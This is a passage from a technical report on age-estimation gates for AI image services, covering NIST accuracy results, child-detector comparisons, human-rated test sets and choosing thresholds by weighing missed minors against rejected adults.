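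*Share of girls aged 14 to 17 passed at T = 25, NIST results to 28 August 2025.*

The rate for yoti-003 more than triples, while the rate for idemia-001 barely changes. Unissey-001 does slightly better on the webcam photos, though its error rate on the office photos is high. Boys' rates move in the same direction for all five. A provider therefore can't add a standard allowance for bad lighting to an office-photo result, because the right allowance depends on the product.

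The border and application sets might differ in other ways, such as the mix of ages, so Hanaoka and colleagues also compared photos of the same people from both sets, taken no more than two years apart. Most algorithms gave worse estimates on the border photos. For example, the typical error of dermalog-001 for East African women grew by 3.9 years, although 24% of the women got a better estimate from their border photo. NIST has not worked out how much of the added error comes from blur, darkness or the angle of the head, so a provider can't use these results to decide which fault to screen for first.

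Some photographs are so poor that the software gives no estimate. This was rare in the NIST test, but jumio-000 failed on 4.3% of the border photos of people aged 18 to 24. The cautious rule for a gate is to send such cases to the fallback check, and the provider should then count the adults among them as false rejections.

Glasses have a smaller and less predictable effect. NIST compared border photos of 9,181 people aged 14 to 36, each photographed both with and without glasses. Dermalog-001 and incode-000 overestimated age more when people wore glasses. For yoti-001 this was true only of women, and roc-000 overestimated more when the glasses were off. The application photos contain no glasses, so the miss rates by single year of age don't reflect this effect. Testing a product on people with glasses is easy, and a provider with a user gate should probably do it before relying on those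 rates.

### One man's face over 22 years

Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits, taken between the ages of 20 and 43, show how age estimators perform on the same person over many years, which a test with one or two pictures per person cannot. The first algorithms overestimated his age by about five years, and many later entries did no better. In the August 2025 results, the 33 algorithms' average errors on his pictures ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years, and 19 of them had an average error above five years.

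One man's pictures cannot show how common such faces are, but they do show that the risk of a miss varies from person to person. A miss rate of 2.4% is an average across 17-year-olds, not each one's chance of passing. Some will almost never pass, while a few with older-looking faces may pass on most days. At a user gate, checking those few again with the same software will catch fewer of them than one might expect, because the second estimate is likely to be wrong in the same direction.

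Day-to-day noise also makes a minor more likely to pass a gate that allows retries. Take a 17-year-old whose estimates average 23 and vary from photo to photo with a standard deviation of two years. Each photo has about a 16% chance of being estimated at 25 or older. If the errors on different photos are independent, the chance that at least one of four photos reaches 25 is about 50%. NIST's published rates are for single photographs, so a provider that permits several attempts should measure the miss rate per person across all allowed attempts.

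### The evidence on yes/no classifiers

NIST's software interface has one function that returns an age and another that returns whether the person has reached a given age. Developers could use the second to submit a classifier trained for that one decision. NIST's finding that such classifiers did no better rests on little evidence. In the first round, five of the six developers had the second function call the first and compare the result with the threshold. Their two sets of results match because the same estimator produced both.

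The sixth developer, Unissey, seemed to do better. At a challenge age of 25, its yes/no function passed 6.1% of boys aged 14 to 17 in the application photos, compared with 10.7% for its age estimates. NIST's rule accepts an estimate of 25, but Unissey's yes/no function required an estimate above 25. Because Unissey's software estimates age in whole years, this effectively raised the challenge age to 26, which explains the lower rate.

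Nobody has really shown whether a purpose-built classifier could perform better. In the Unissey case, where estimates were in whole years, changing the rule from "25 or over" to "over 25" cut the miss rate by more than two-fifths. A provider should therefore write down which rule its gate uses and test that exact rule.

### Results from 2026

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers the 15 May 2026 edition of NIST's results. A new entry from the German company Dermalog had the lowest miss rate at a challenge age of 25: 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. The article doesn't specify which ages this rate covers. If it refers to 17-year-olds, it is slightly better than the 1.9% that idemia-002 achieved by August 2025, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error. If it also covers younger teenagers, it is not an improvement.

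The same update included the first result for Onfido, an algorithm from the company Entrust. Its false-rejection rate was 6.0% for women, the lowest so far, and 12.8% for men, the second lowest. Biometric Update does not give the algorithm's miss rate alongside these figures. An algorithm can achieve a low false-rejection rate by overestimating ages, so a low rate is good only if the miss rate is low too.

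NIST updated the results again on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo. By then it also reported results for ages 13 to 16, for services that want to identify younger teenagers. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, finds that the rankings shift with the weight given to each age, the people in the photographs, the image resolution and the threshold. The results for a provider's own age limit and type of image are therefore much more useful to it than the overall ranking.

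### Other trials and vendors' own figures

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which reported in 2025, tested working products on live volunteers, including school pupils. A live trial can pick up problems that NIST's tests on stored photographs miss, such as confusing instructions or a poor phone camera. But it involves far fewer people than NIST's hundreds of thousands, so it is less able to measure a rare error, such as one 14-year-old in a thousand passing. Australia's main policy interest was a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and a result at that threshold can't replace a miss rate measured among 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25.

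Vendors choose which results to advertise. In July 2026, Bynn Intelligence announced that its algorithm ranked first in NIST's evaluation for ages 13 to 16. The ranking was for "true positive rate", one of several measures. A provider enforcing a limit of 18 learns little from it, because the hardest cases at that limit are 17-year-olds.

Companies also tend to quote a standard deviation next to the MAE, a practice Hanaoka and colleagues treat with some caution. The standard deviation measures how much the size of the error varies from person to person. An estimator that overestimated every age by exactly five years would have a standard deviation of zero, but it would pass every 17-year-old at a challenge age of 22.

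The least obvious trap is the definition of "minors". Suppose a vendor tests roc-000 on equal numbers of children of every age from 6 to 17, with a challenge age of 25. If no child under 14 passes, the miss rate for "under-18s" is 1.9%, but the rate for 17-year-olds alone is 10.3%. Both figures are correct, but the vendor is more likely to advertise the first. A provider should ask for the miss rate at each year of age, measured at the threshold it plans to use, the number of people tested at each age, and a description of the photographs.

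## Checking whether those error rates hold for generated images

In the NIST photographs a real person faces an official's camera, and NIST knows when that person was born. A picture from an image model may meet none of these conditions. The woman at the casino table may have turned towards the dealer, her face may be a tiny part of the poster, or the model may have drawn her as a cartoon. She also has no date of birth. So a provider can't assume that a miss rate measured on office photographs will hold for its own output.

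Direct tests on generated faces are scarce. There is more evidence from ordinary web pictures, which share many of the same difficulties.

### Hidden faces and whole scenes

A facial age estimator can estimate age only when it detects a face. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for testing child detectors that includes cartoons, statues and people whose faces are out of view. The researchers took captioned images from the web, kept those in which software had found a human figure, and labelled 10,000 of them by hand. They judged that 1,675 showed someone under 18.

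DeepSeek-V3, a language model that read only the captions, found 45.9% of the child images. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that estimates an age range for each face, found 61.0% when the researchers compared the middle of the range with 18, and 64.1% when they used the bottom of the range. The best method flagged an image if either the caption or a face suggested a child. It found 75.3% of the child images and also flagged 8.2% of the images without a child.

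Amazon's service found no face in 15.5% of the child images, so raising the threshold could not increase its detection rate beyond 84.5%. At that detection rate, it also flagged 72.1% of the images without children.

A provider must therefore decide what the gate does when it finds a person but no face. Kireev and colleagues counted such images as "no child". If a gate held them instead, Amazon's miss rate would fall from 35.9% to 20.4%, but the share of child-free images wrongly held could rise from 5.1% to about 33%. Sending these images to a second model that examines the whole scene seems better.

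Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested that option among more than 20 child detectors in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They used the same captioned set and a second set of 2,000 web images, all with a detectable face. The table below includes LLaVA-7B, a small open multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images), which the researchers asked whether each picture contained a child.

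| Detector | Captioned set: missed | Captioned set: wrongly flagged | Face set: missed | Face set: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, caption only | 41.2% | 5.9% | 32.5% | 7.0% |
| MiVOLO, face only | 53.7% | 1.8% | 40.9% | 1.5% |
| MiVOLO, face and body | 53.1% | 1.6% | 40.9% | 1.3% |
| cvut_003, face only | 36.3% | 3.3% | 24.1% | 1.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition, face only | 35.9% | 5.1% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
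| LLaVA-7B, whole image | 12.1% | 10.9% | 19.8% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-7B with caption, plus keyword search | 6.1% | 35.0% | 12.7% | 18.1% |

*Share of child images missed and of other images wrongly flagged, from Creţu and colleagues.*

The ranking of classifiers depends on the image set. LLaVA-7B missed far fewer children than Amazon's service on the captioned set, where many faces are hidden or small, but missed more on the face set. Giving MiVOLO, a leading open age estimator, the body as well as the face made almost no difference. Amazon's service combined with DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest miss rate on the face set, 7.6%, and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the images without children.

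These figures are much worse than NIST's, partly because of the threshold. Creţu and colleagues compared estimated ages with 18, without a buffer, while the NIST miss rates quoted earlier assume a challenge age of 25 or more. A challenge age of 25 would presumably reduce misses on visible faces, but not on faces the software fails to detect. The caption results also may not apply to a gate that reads the user's prompt, because the captions in both the carefully cleaned first set and the barely cleaned face set were written to describe existing web pictures.

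Scenes with several people raise another problem, because the gate rejects a picture if anyone in it appears to be a minor. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of pictures of one adult. If its errors on different faces are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of pictures showing ten adults around a casino table. A false-rejection rate measured on portraits is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for crowd scenes.

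### Awkward poses, poor images and a change of dataset

The evidence is more encouraging when the face is visible but the picture is poor. In *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors*, Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues (2025) built two test sets from photographs of real people with recorded ages. One has about 39,000 fairly ordinary pictures, and the other has about 20,000 chosen for extreme poses, strong expressions or poor image quality.

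They set each model's threshold so that 1% of the minors in the ordinary set passed as adults, which they call a 1% false-adult rate. To reach that rate with a plain age estimator, they had to raise the threshold from 18 to 32, and the estimator then held about 120 adults for every 100 minors. Their best model at this rate, which had extra outputs trained to judge whether someone was under 12, 15, 18 or 21, held about 68 adults for every 100 minors.

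A provider shouldn't copy the threshold of 32, because it is specific to one estimator whose training data contained far more adults than minors, which pushed its estimates for minors upwards. The test also includes many young children, so the miss rate among 17-year-olds is probably higher than the overall 1%.

This study suggests that a classifier trained for a yes/no decision can beat an age estimate with a threshold, a question NIST's results could not settle. Some of the gain came from cleaner training data, but models with an under-18 output still did better than age-only models trained on the same cleaned data.

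With the same thresholds, the plain estimator's miss rate rose from 1.0% to 1.9% on the difficult pictures, while the best model's stayed at 1.0%. Both held back more adults for each minor they caught, although the two sets also differ in their mix of ages. Whether a threshold tuned on good photographs misses more minors on bad ones therefore depends on the model.

In a closely related model, errors within each age group barely changed with the sideways angle of the face. Poor image quality mattered more. The model missed about 1% of minors overall, but about 3% in the blurriest and lowest-contrast pictures and 7% in those with the weakest colour. A provider whose image model offers soft-focus or faded styles should test those styles separately.

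Age estimators make larger errors on kinds of pictures that were absent from their training data. Gaul and colleagues trained one estimator only on mugshots. Its MAE was 3.2 years on other mugshots from the same collection, but 9.4 years on a set of varied web photographs and 11.3 years on a set of celebrity pictures. Training on several collections together removed most of this extra error on those collections. Generated pictures are also new to most estimators, so a similar increase in error is plausible, though these experiments don't measure it.

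Some free tools estimate age poorly even on ordinary photographs. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reports that DeepFace, a widely used open-source package, had an average error of 18.7 years on 261 pictures of people aged 16 or under. An underestimate cannot exceed a person's actual age, so DeepFace must have greatly overestimated many of these ages. A depicted-person gate built on it would release many pictures of children. The MiVOLO-based system in the same test had an average error of 4.75 years.

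### Make-up, smiles and drawings

Generated portraits often look like advertising, with flawless skin and faces wearing make-up. *Your ID, please?* (Davis and Attard‐Johnson, 2022) describes earlier work in which full make-up made 20-year-old women look 1.4 years older and women of 40 and 50 look 1.5 years younger. If make-up also raises a classifier's age estimates for young women, a 17-year-old wearing it is more likely to pass. Retouching that removes wrinkles could make older adults look younger and cause false rejections, though at 18 there are few wrinkles to remove. The effect of retouching is a guess based on how people judge age.

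Smiling also makes people look older. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* (Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, 2022) compared human viewers with AI estimators and found stronger biases in the AI. Image models produce many smiling faces, so a test made up of neutral passport poses may understate the miss rate.

For drawn styles, even the direction of the error is unclear. Kireev and colleagues cite a study of 980 faces from children's book illustrations, in which estimators trained on photographs did poorly. In their own set, Amazon's service also missed some drawn children because it found no face. Gaul and colleagues removed cartoons from their data as invalid images, so their results don't cover drawings. A provider that lets users choose a cartoon style needs a separate error rate for it and should probably use a whole-image model for those images.

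### The age in the prompt and the age in the picture

A provider can use the prompt as a substitute for a birth date only if image models draw the age that users request. If they do, the provider could label an image "23" when a user asked for a woman of 23, and check the classifier against that label.

In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) gave 12,960 prompts to each of three image models. The prompts covered 212 nationalities and 30 ages from 10 to 78, divided equally between men and women. The researchers then estimated the age of the person in each picture with MiVOLO and a commercial estimator called JAM. The average gap between the prompted and estimated age ranged from 3.0 to 5.3 years, depending on the pairing of image model and estimator.

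For prompted ages 10 to 19, JAM's estimates differed from the prompted age by an average of 1.9 years for Stable Diffusion 3.5 images and 4.8 years for Flux images. The Flux estimates still rose fairly reliably with the prompted age (a correlation of 0.83), which suggests a shift in one direction more than random scatter. Across all ages, JAM's estimates were on average above the prompted age for Flux and below it for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

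JAM estimated that 2–3% of the pictures from those two image models were more than 11 years too young and another 3–5% were more than 11 years too old.

The study's data don't show whether the image model or the estimator caused a given gap. If the prompt specifies 23 and JAM estimates 18, Flux may have generated a teenager, or JAM may have underestimated the age of a woman who looks 23 to people. Human ratings of the images could have separated the two explanations, but the study didn't include any. Its figures show that the prompted age is a bad label, but they can't be used as error rates for the estimators.

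*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports slightly more reassuring results. It tested FairFace, a classifier that sorts faces into broad age groups, on controlled portraits from eight image models. Accuracy was consistent with the 73% FairFace achieved on photographs of real people, and most errors fell in a neighbouring age group. Here too, the intended ages came from the prompts, and groups such as 10–19 and 20–29 are too wide to show how accurate the classifier is around 18.

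### Multimodal models as age estimators

A provider that already uses a multimodal model to check images against its policies could ask the same model to estimate age. Results are mixed on whether this works better than a specialised estimator. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) compared its own estimator with three multimodal models, including Gemma 4, and its estimator had the lowest error on every dataset. However, that estimator had received extra training on those datasets, and the multimodal models had not. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which multimodal models performed better.

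Imgrund and colleagues also found that multimodal models sometimes estimate age by recognising the person and recalling that person's age. Gemma 3 gave an age of 50 for a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32, which is close to his age when the model's training data ended. They estimate that recognition shifted the answers for known celebrities by an average of 1.2 years in Gemma 3 and 1.5 years in Gemini 3 Flash.

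People who aren't famous may be affected too. On 1,002 photographs of 82 such people, the errors of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 formed two clusters, while MiVOLO's formed one. The researchers suspect that the models sometimes mistook an unknown face for a celebrity's. If so, a synthetic teenager who resembles a 40-year-old film star could receive an estimate far above 18. The researchers did not test synthetic faces, so a provider should look for this second cluster in its own results.

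*VLAgeBench* (2026) also used only real faces, and the models it tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision) are now old. A provider choosing a current multimodal model will have to run its own comparison on generated images.

### How well people judge ages near 18

Human judgement is the only available standard for the age of a fully synthetic person, and it is imprecise. *Asymmetric contextual effects in age perception* reports that early research found an average error of three to four years, but later studies with more faces and more viewers found six to eight. People may judge age more accurately from video than from photographs. *Are estimates of faces’ ages less accurate when they wear sunglasses* compares an average error of 6.4 years in a study using photographs with 5.1 years in one using videos of people talking, although the studies differed in other ways.

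Viewers tend to think young adults are older than they are. Davis and Attard‐Johnson asked 68 people to judge photographs of 22 women aged 18 to 21, each shown for two seconds. They overestimated the women's ages by about two years when the women had bare faces, and by about four years when they wore make-up and a face mask. Averaged over all the photographs, one viewer's estimates were 2.3 years too low, another's were 15 years too high, and only eight of the 68 came within a year of the correct average.

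Professional experience may not help much. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier study in which forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists judged whether physically mature young women were under 18. They did no better than lay people, and both groups did poorly. A single trained reviewer is therefore a weak source of labels for this age range. There is also less evidence for 15- to 17-year-olds than for young adults, because most of these experiments used photographs only of people over 18.

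People tend to overestimate the ages of young adults, which complicates the use of NIST's figures. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average overestimate for adults aged 20 to 39 at about four years. An estimator that is perfectly accurate against birth dates will give 19 for a real 19-year-old whom a panel sees as 22. It will also give 19 for a synthetic woman who looks the same, but that is three years too low, because she has no birth date and 22 is her only age. Against apparent age, such an estimator would miss fewer minors and reject more adults than its NIST results suggest. However, many estimators overestimate young adults as people do, so their results against birth dates and apparent age may be closer. A provider can find out only by comparing its classifier's estimates with a panel's.

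### Building a test set without birth dates

Ganel and colleagues separate two quantities that a provider needs. The perceived age of a picture is the average of the raters' guesses. The spread is the average distance of those guesses from that perceived age, and computing it requires no birth date:

perceived age P = (1/R) × Σ rater's guess

spread = (1/R) × Σ |rater's guess − P|

Here R is the number of raters. The ten guesses in the earlier panel example ran from 15 to 30, with a perceived age of 20. Their distances from 20 add up to 32 years, so the spread is 3.2 years. If a classifier estimates 21.4 for the same picture, its error is +1.4 years, well within the spread of the raters' guesses.

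A provider could build its set in the following way.

1. **Collect lawful, non-sexual pictures only.** The provider's own image model can supply portraits, adverts and everyday scenes in the styles, poses and group sizes that its users request. If a sexual image turns up by accident, staff should remove it and follow the company's legal procedure. They should not pass it to raters.

2. **Take extra pictures with apparent ages from 15 to 25.** Since the prompt is unreliable, three or four raters can first give each picture a rough age. Staff then add pictures until every year in that range has enough. This makes the set unlike real traffic, so the provider should report errors for each year of apparent age and avoid a single overall rate.

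3. **Recruit many raters of different ages and backgrounds.** In Davis and Attard‐Johnson's study, older viewers overestimated more when the women wore make-up or masks, so a panel of students might give different labels from a panel of pensioners. A French study, *Chronic and immediate refined carbohydrate consumption and facial attractiveness*, collected about 16 age estimates for each face, which is a sensible starting point.

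4. **Keep the judgements independent.** Raters should see the whole picture but not the prompt, the classifier's estimate or other people's answers. They should give an age in years for the youngest-looking person. Ganel and colleagues advise against showing a rater the same person twice, and they present the faces in random order.

5. **Check the raters.** The French team showed three photographs again at the end to find unreliable raters. A provider can do the same, using the repeats only for this check. It should fix the rule for excluding people beforehand and never drop someone merely for guessing low.

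6. **Record every guess.** The file should hold the perceived age, the spread and the share of raters who guessed under 18. The provider then applies its chosen rule for calling a picture "minor", such as three raters in ten.

7. **Keep the disputed pictures.** Kireev and colleagues left 63 images out of their evaluation because two annotators could not agree. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but disputed pictures are the ones a threshold near 18 has to handle. The provider should report results with and without them.

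8. **Divide the set in two.** One half serves to choose the threshold, and the other remains untouched until the final test.

Labels are more reliable when more people rate each picture. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of five years, the average of four raters has a standard error of 5/√4, or 2.5 years, and the average of 16 has a standard error of 1.25 years. The share of "under 18" votes is even less reliable. If 30% of all possible viewers would say "minor", the share in a panel of 16 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so under a three-in-ten rule a second panel could easily reverse the label. Having a new panel rate a few hundred of the pictures would show how often this happens.

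Two annotators can agree almost perfectly overall and still give unreliable labels near the legal age. Kireev and colleagues report an agreement score of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but the annotators discussed their differences, and most of the pictures presumably showed obvious adults or young children. A set concentrated between ages 15 and 25 will produce much more disagreement, even when the raters are careful.

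Even a well-made set of this kind contains no sexual images, so it cannot test the gate's most serious use, which is blocking sexual images of children. A classifier that is accurate on clothed people in everyday scenes may do worse on sexual images, where pose, framing and visible body differ. Companies generally cannot lawfully create the images needed to measure this. The UK's planned system of approved testers might eventually supply some of the missing evidence.

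The set also can't replace the birth-date labels that uploads of real people need. It gives no base rate, because the provider chose the mix of ages. Its error rates apply only to the image model that made the pictures. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 shifted JAM's estimates in opposite directions, so a provider that replaces its image model needs new pictures and a new panel, even if the classifier stays the same.

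## Weighing missed minors against rejected adults

With a good test set, a provider can measure the miss rate and the false-rejection rate at every challenge age. To choose between challenge ages, it also has to decide how much worse a missed minor is than a false rejection. It can express this as a cost ratio (R), the number of false rejections that are as bad as one missed minor. At R = 200, the provider should accept up to 200 more false rejections to miss one fewer minor.

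### The cost rule

Suppose there is a probability p that the woman on the casino poster counts as a minor. Let a false rejection cost 1, so that a missed minor costs R, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the poster has an expected cost of p × R, because the release is a mistake only if she counts as a minor. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

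p × R > 1 − p

which rearranges to

p > 1 / (1 + R)

At R = 200 the limit is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the gate should block the poster even if the provider is 99% sure that the woman counts as an adult. The limit would be 50% at a ratio of 1, about 9% at a ratio of 10, and about 0.1% at a ratio of 1,000.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule for any choice between two actions whose mistakes have different costs. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Multiplying every cost by the same number changes none of the decisions, so a provider needs to know only the ratio between the costs of the two mistakes.

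### How the base rate enters

An age estimator returns an age such as 21.4, not the probability that someone is a minor. The provider has to work out from held-out data how often cases with similar estimates involve minors, and the answer depends on the base rate of minors.

Suppose half the cases in a test set involve minors, and 20% of the cases with estimates near 23 do, or one minor for every four adults. In real traffic, only 1% of cases involve minors, so there are 99 adults for each minor instead of one. Among estimates near 23, there is then one minor for every 4 × 99 = 396 adults, and the probability that a case involves a minor falls from 20% to about 0.25%. At R = 200, the gate should release these cases, although it would block them if it used the 20% from the test set. If 5% of the traffic involved minors, the probability would be 1.3% and the gate should block them.

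In general, with odds meaning p / (1 − p), b the base rate in the test set and b′ the base rate in real traffic:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

Elkan proves an equivalent formula. The formula assumes that the traffic differs from the test set only in its proportion of minors. That assumption fails if, say, the minors in the test set are mostly 9 and those in the traffic are mostly 17.

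A provider can use the same reasoning to compare two challenge ages without calculating a probability for each case. Raising the challenge age is worthwhile if

R > [(1 − b) / b] × (rise in false-rejection rate) / (fall in miss rate)

where b is the base rate in real traffic. The right-hand side is the number of extra adults rejected for each extra minor caught, so it is the break-even ratio for that step. In the ten-case table from the first section, going from 21 to 25 caught one more minor and rejected one more adult, which gives a break-even ratio of 1. With the same error rates and 1% minors, the break-even ratio would be 99.

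### NIST's two weighted averages

The miss rate in this formula is an average over minors of different ages, so somebody has to decide how much each age counts. Hanaoka and colleagues define two weighted averages for the purpose. They call the weighted miss rate "ineffectiveness":

ineffectiveness = Σ (wᵢ × aᵢ × mᵢ) / Σ (wᵢ × aᵢ), summed over ages below the legal age

Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, aᵢ is the chance that someone of that age would try to get past the check, and mᵢ is the miss rate at that age. "Inconvenience" is the matching average of false-rejection rates from the legal age up, where aᵢ is now the chance that an adult of that age would use the service. In its published inconvenience figures, NIST weights every age from 18 to 71 equally.

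Nobody knows how many teenagers would try. Hanaoka and colleagues call their model of this ad hoc and expect local analysts to replace it. In the text, they assume that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, which fits the formula aᵢ = 0.6 × e^(i − 17). But in the formula printed in their report, the chance falls with age, so a 14-year-old counts about 20 times as much as a 17-year-old.

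The published ineffectiveness figures follow the printed formula. For the middling algorithm roc-000 at a challenge age of 25, applying the printed weights to its miss rates at ages 14 to 17 gives the published figure of 3.0%, while the weights described in the text give 8.5%. Anyone who takes the published figure as the miss rate among the teenagers most likely to try to get past the gate will underestimate that rate by a factor of nearly three.

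The chance of "trying" has no direct meaning for a depicted-person gate, so the provider should replace wᵢ × aᵢ with each apparent age's share of the pictures of minors that reach the gate.

### A worked example with 1% minors

The table gives both averages for roc-000 and for regula-000, one of the leading algorithms. The corrected rows use the weights described in NIST's text. They cover only two challenge ages because NIST does not tabulate miss rates by single year of age for challenge ages 22 or 31.

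| | T = 22 | T = 25 | T = 28 | T = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roc-000, ineffectiveness as published | 13.1% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| roc-000, ineffectiveness corrected | – | 8.5% | 1.9% | – |
| roc-000, inconvenience | 4.9% | 9.9% | 15.7% | 22.1% |
| regula-000, ineffectiveness as published | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| regula-000, ineffectiveness corrected | – | 1.9% | 0.4% | – |
| regula-000, inconvenience | 6.9% | 12.6% | 19.0% | 25.5% |

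*Application photos, legal age 18, NIST results to 28 August 2025. Corrected rows calculated from NIST's miss rates at ages 14 to 17.*

In a million cases, 10,000 of them involving minors and the rest adults, raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 with roc-000 catches about 662 more minors and rejects about 57,400 more adults. That is about 87 more rejected adults for each additional minor caught, so the change is worthwhile at R = 200.

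Using the published figures, a provider with R = 200 would have made a different choice and stopped at 25. The break-even ratios from those figures are about 49 for raising the threshold from 22 to 25, 239 for 25 to 28, and 1,270 for 28 to 31.

The best challenge age for roc-000 is fairly clear even without the corrected figures. Its miss rate rises with age, so giving more weight to 17-year-olds can only raise the published 13.1% at a challenge age of 22. The break-even ratio for going from 22 to 25 is therefore at most 108. For going from 28 to 31, it is at least 335, even if the higher challenge age stopped every remaining minor. Of the four settings, 28 is the best for any ratio from about 100 to 330, so the provider doesn't need to know whether its true ratio is 150 or 250.

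With regula-000, raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 catches only about 144 more minors and rejects about 63,400 more adults. The break-even ratio is about 440, so at R = 200 the provider should not go to 28. The choice between 22 and 25 is less certain. On the published figures, the break-even ratio for that step is about 314, which favours 22, but those figures underweight 17-year-olds. With the corrected weights, 25 is better if the weighted miss rate at 22 is above about 4.7%. In another NIST table, the miss rate for 17-year-olds falls below 10% at a challenge age of 22 and below 5% at 23. Since 17-year-olds carry nearly two-thirds of the corrected weight, 25 is probably right.

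So the weaker estimator needs a challenge age of 28 and the better one needs about 25. The better estimator rejects fewer adults mostly because of this lower challenge age, since the two reject similar numbers of adults when the challenge age is the same. At 25, a perfect estimator would reject adults at seven of the 54 ages in NIST's average, or 13.0% of adults, compared with 12.6% for regula-000 and 9.9% for roc-000. The figure for roc-000 is lower because it overestimates the ages of more young adults.

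NIST weights ages 18 to 71 equally, which suits few generative services because people in adverts and invented scenes are often young. If the adults in a provider's pictures were spread evenly over ages 18 to 35, raising the threshold from 25 to 28 would reject about another 17% of them, and the break-even ratio for roc-000 would rise from 87 to about 250. A provider with R = 200 would therefore keep the threshold at 25. A later section covers which adults are rejected.

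### Rarer minors and small numbers

If only 0.1% of cases involve minors, every break-even ratio is about ten times as high. Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 then needs a ratio of about 875 for roc-000 and 4,400 for regula-000, so at R = 200 it is not worthwhile for either classifier. At that R, the change becomes worthwhile once more than about 0.44% of cases involve minors for roc-000, or more than about 2.2% for regula-000.

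A service that rarely shows minors gets a looser gate because, when minors are rarer, tightening the threshold by the same amount rejects more adults for each minor it catches. Each missed minor still counts as much as 200 false rejections. A provider that finds this result perverse may have a higher ratio in mind, and should change the ratio openly.

Often the provider knows the base rate only roughly. Suppose it thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally likely. Because the expected loss from a fixed challenge age rises linearly with the base rate, the provider can use the average, 0.55%. The break-even ratio for moving roc-000 to 28 is then about 158, so the move is worthwhile at R = 200. If the provider had used 0.1% as a "conservative" estimate of the number of minors, it would have chosen a looser gate.

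A provider choosing between two classifiers can adjust the threshold of either one later, when it knows the base rate better. For medical tests, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes a score that averages a classifier's cost-weighted performance over a plausible range of base rates. A provider could compare age estimators the same way.

The share of minors among the people checked by user gates is probably far higher than the 1% in the example. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026, puts the number of under-18s who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. That would be 1% of its users only if ChatGPT had about ten billion users, more than the world's population.

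Rounding is a serious problem when the miss rates are this small. The published ineffectiveness of regula-000 falls from 0.3% to 0.1% between thresholds of 25 and 28, which gives a break-even ratio of about 3,170. Before rounding, the fall could have been anything from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2,100 to 6,300. Between 28 and 31 the published figure doesn't change, so the formula would divide by zero. Rounding matters less for the corrected figures, where the ratio of 440 could be anywhere from about 410 to 470.

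Small test sets distort the break-even ratio more than rounding does. In a test with 500 minors, raising regula-000's threshold from 25 to 28 should catch about seven more minors, but by chance the number could easily be three or twelve. The break-even ratio would be about 1,060 with three and about 260 with twelve. A provider should calculate with raw counts instead of rounded percentages, and check whether it would still choose the same threshold if the count changed this much.

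### What belongs in each cost

The harm from a missed minor depends on the kind of image the gate lets through. A casino poster with a model who looks 17 may break an advertising rule but is unlikely to hurt anyone badly. A sexual image made from a photo of a real child harms that child, who may have to live with it for years. A sexual image of a synthetic child has no such victim, but the UK government's argument about identifying real victims still applies.

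Using one ratio for all subjects would be odd. Elkan's framework also lets losses vary from case to case. When a bank approves a fraudulent payment, for example, it loses the amount of the payment. A provider could weigh a missed minor 10 times as heavily as a rejected adult in gambling scenes, and several thousand times as heavily in anything sexual. The ratio of 10 means blocking a picture when the probability of a minor exceeds 9%. The provider would need a second classifier to sort outputs by subject, and its mistakes would put some pictures behind the wrong threshold.

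Legal liability also counts when weighing missed minors, but it is a poor substitute for the harm to them. A company that counts only its expected fines will give missed minors little weight relative to rejected adults wherever the law is weak or enforcement is slow, even though the harm to children is no smaller there. Liability also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of pictures, since one widely reported failure may bring an investigation when a hundred unnoticed ones did not. Where the law offers a defence for reasonable precautions, liability may depend heavily on whether the company can justify its threshold.

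Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same starting point. If a provider counts a lawsuit as a loss when the gate misses a minor, and the avoided lawsuit as a gain when the gate catches one, it counts the lawsuit twice, and its ratio of missed-minor to rejected-adult costs will be too high.

The greatest harm from a false rejection is usually the loss of a lawful use, and its size depends on what the adult can do next. A designer whose image of a casino player is rejected loses perhaps a minute asking for an older-looking one, while a woman refused the use of her own photo loses more. When the classifier checks the user's age, the loss can last as long as the account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI plans to default ChatGPT to the under-18 version when it can't confirm a user's age with confidence, and to let adults unlock the rest by proving their age.

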